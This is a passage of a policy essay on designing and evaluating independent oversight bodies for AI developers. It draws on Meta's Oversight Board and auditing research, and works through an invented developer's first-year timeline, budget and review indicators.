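The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board require different people's consent for different changes. Two-thirds of the members can change most of their own procedures, but they need Meta's consent to change how they review cases. Meta can change the rules on which users may appeal, and about what, after consulting the board and getting the consent of the trustees, whom Meta appointed. It doesn't need a vote of the members, so it could reduce the board's supply of cases against their wishes, as long as the change didn't contradict the charter.

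An AI developer could adopt a simpler rule. For the first year, the developer and the body could make any change they agreed on. After that, they could still agree to add powers, but removing one would also need the nominating panel's consent and would take effect a year later. No change would apply to a review already under way. The developer could still correct mistakes by appealing on the facts, publishing its objections or proposing a new rule, but not by replacing the people who had made the decision.

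The grounds for removing a member need precise wording, because "unprofessional conduct" could cover almost any unwelcome remark. A developer can also remove a member informally, for example by cancelling their login or building pass, so the charter should treat any suspension of access longer than five days as a removal, with the same right of appeal.

The body's funding needs similar protection. In the 2020 press call, Facebook said it would use two or three years of the trust's accounts to start an internal discussion about an endowment. According to the Oversight Board, the company later made another irrevocable payment, of $150 million. By 2026, however, the board again depended on Meta's willingness to pay. If a developer intends to create an endowment, the charter should state its date and amount.

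### Signs that the body works

Nobody can count the disasters an oversight body has prevented, so anyone judging it needs indirect measures. Researchers who study financial auditors have the same difficulty. DeFond and Zhang (2014) observe in *A Review of Archival Auditing Research* that researchers use many indirect measures of audit quality, with little guidance on how to choose among them.

The number of problems an auditor reports is an especially unreliable measure. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied thousands of audits of factory working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the same factory before or if the factory was paying for the audit. A low count may therefore reflect the auditor's ties to the factory more than its working conditions.

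| Sign | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from request to access | Until everything has arrived; give the longest wait as well as the median | Members may ask only for easy documents |
| Share of requests refused | Count partial answers separately | Members may not know what to ask about |
| Redactions contested | Include how many a neutral judge reversed | A low number can mean few redactions or timid overseers |
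| Recommendations carried out | Only those that someone outside the developer has confirmed | Easy recommendations raise the share |
| Decisions changed | Include changes the developer makes after members start asking questions | A developer can add features to a proposal in order to give them up |
| Dissents recorded | Dissents per vote, with reasons | Members may settle their differences in discussion, or hide them |
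| Unexplained departures | Members and staff who leave early without giving a public reason | People may stay at a useless body because the job is comfortable |

Departures need interpretation even when the reasons for them are clear. The nine resignations from Axon's board showed that its members were independent, but also that the company had stopped listening to them.

A company can answer most of its overseer's questions and still withhold important information. The Oversight Board sent Facebook 156 questions about the decisions the board published up to the end of June 2021. According to the board, Facebook answered 130 and partly answered 12, so it refused 14, or 9%. But Digital Watch's *Facebook's Oversight board demands more transparency* reports that the board also found Facebook had not been open about cross-check, an internal system for double-checking decisions about certain high-profile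 users. That omission probably mattered more than most of the refusals.

A full reply does not mean that the company will act, either. In the third quarter of 2022, the Oversight Board rated all of Meta's initial responses to its new recommendations as at least "somewhat comprehensive". Yet by then Meta had fully or partly carried out only 27% of the board's recommendations. The choice of definition matters just as much. The board's figure of 74% for 2024 falls to 19% when counting only the 60 recommendations that published information shows Meta had fully carried out, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Adding the 47 partly carried out brings the share to 34%.

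Repeating some of the work is a better test than any of these counts. In Gujarat, engineers who repeated auditors' measurements exposed false reports that the audits alone would not have revealed. An outside reviewer could reopen two of the body's closed cases each year, chosen at random, and check whether they reach the same conclusion from the same records.

### When the body never objects

A body that approves every release for a year may be effective, because engineers fix problems early to avoid an objection. But managers may also be ignoring it and making the important decisions elsewhere, or its members may be captured, meaning they have become too close to the developer to object.

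The developer's records can help distinguish these explanations. If the body is effective, release plans will have changed between the first draft and the version that members approved, and engineers will be able to explain why. If managers are ignoring the body, minutes may show that they fixed launch dates before sending it any papers. If its members are captured, a second team given the same papers will find serious problems that the members didn't raise.

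The body may also have had nothing to object to. If one release in four has a serious flaw, the chance that four in a row have none is 0.75^4, or about 32%. Over 12 releases it falls to about 3%. At four releases a year, one year without objections is therefore weak evidence of anything, but three years without any should prompt an investigation.

### An invented developer's first year

Suppose a developer with 2,000 staff releases a major model in the middle of every third month. Its directors want a nine-member body that can eventually veto a release.

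| Month | Work | Release that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directors list the decisions: major releases, changes to safety thresholds, and responses to serious incidents | None |
| 2–3 | Publish the draft charter and consult staff, customers, evaluators and the public for six weeks | Month 3: an outside evaluator tests the model |
| 4–5 | Publish the final charter with reasons; the panel appoints members, who learn one another's names before accepting | None |
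| 6 | Pay two years' money into a trust and agree access | Month 6: an outside evaluator tests the model |
| 7–8 | Run a pilot on the month 3 release, using only evidence from before the launch | None |
| 9 | Publish the pilot's result and correct the charter | Month 9: the developer must reply to the body before release |
| 10–11 | Begin the power to delay | None |
| 12 | An outside reviewer checks the signs; the developer then makes the powers hard to revoke | Month 12: the first release the body can delay |

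Members may already know how the month 3 model turned out, so in the pilot they should support every criticism with a document from before the launch. The veto begins in month 18, after the body has reviewed three live releases.

A full year's budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nine members working two days a week, at $150,000 each | $1.35 million |
| Eight full-time staff, at $300,000 each | $2.4 million |
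| Outside tests of four releases, at $750,000 each | $3 million |
| Repeats of a fifth of those tests | $0.6 million |
| Legal advice and appeals | $0.5 million |
| Secure office, equipment and travel | $0.65 million |
| **Total** | **$8.5 million** |

The developer therefore pays $17 million into the trust in month 6. If its employees cost an average of $400,000 a year, its payroll is $800 million, and the body adds about 1% to that. By comparison, Schuett and colleagues put the budget of Meta's board at $20 million a year. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 in a year with two meetings. At that rate, nine members would cost only $135,000 a year, but few qualified people would work two days a week for $15,000.

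At month 12 the reviewer, whom the nominating panel chose, reports on the body's first six months:

| Sign | Result | What the reviewer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Days from request to access | Median 4, longest 38 | The longest wait was for training records that members needed for the month 12 release |
| Requests refused | 6 of 120, or 5% | Four of the six concerned one security incident |
| Redactions contested | 3 of 10; a judge reversed 2 | The developer removes too much |
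| Recommendations carried out | The developer reports 12 of 15; the reviewer confirms 7 | The true share is 47%, not 80% |
| Decisions changed | One of two releases, which came out six days late | The body can affect a launch |
| Dissents recorded | 2 in 11 votes | Members are willing to disagree openly |
| Unexplained departures | None | Six months is too short to tell |

The 38-day wait and the four refusals over one incident suggest that the developer shares routine papers quickly and holds back the most important ones, even though the median wait and the refusal rate look good. The directors and the body therefore amend the access clause before making the powers hard to revoke. A neutral expert must now rule on any refusal within five days, and no release can go ahead while records for its review are overdue.

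The veto still begins in month 18. If the directors postponed it until access improved, the managers who were holding back records would have a reason to continue.
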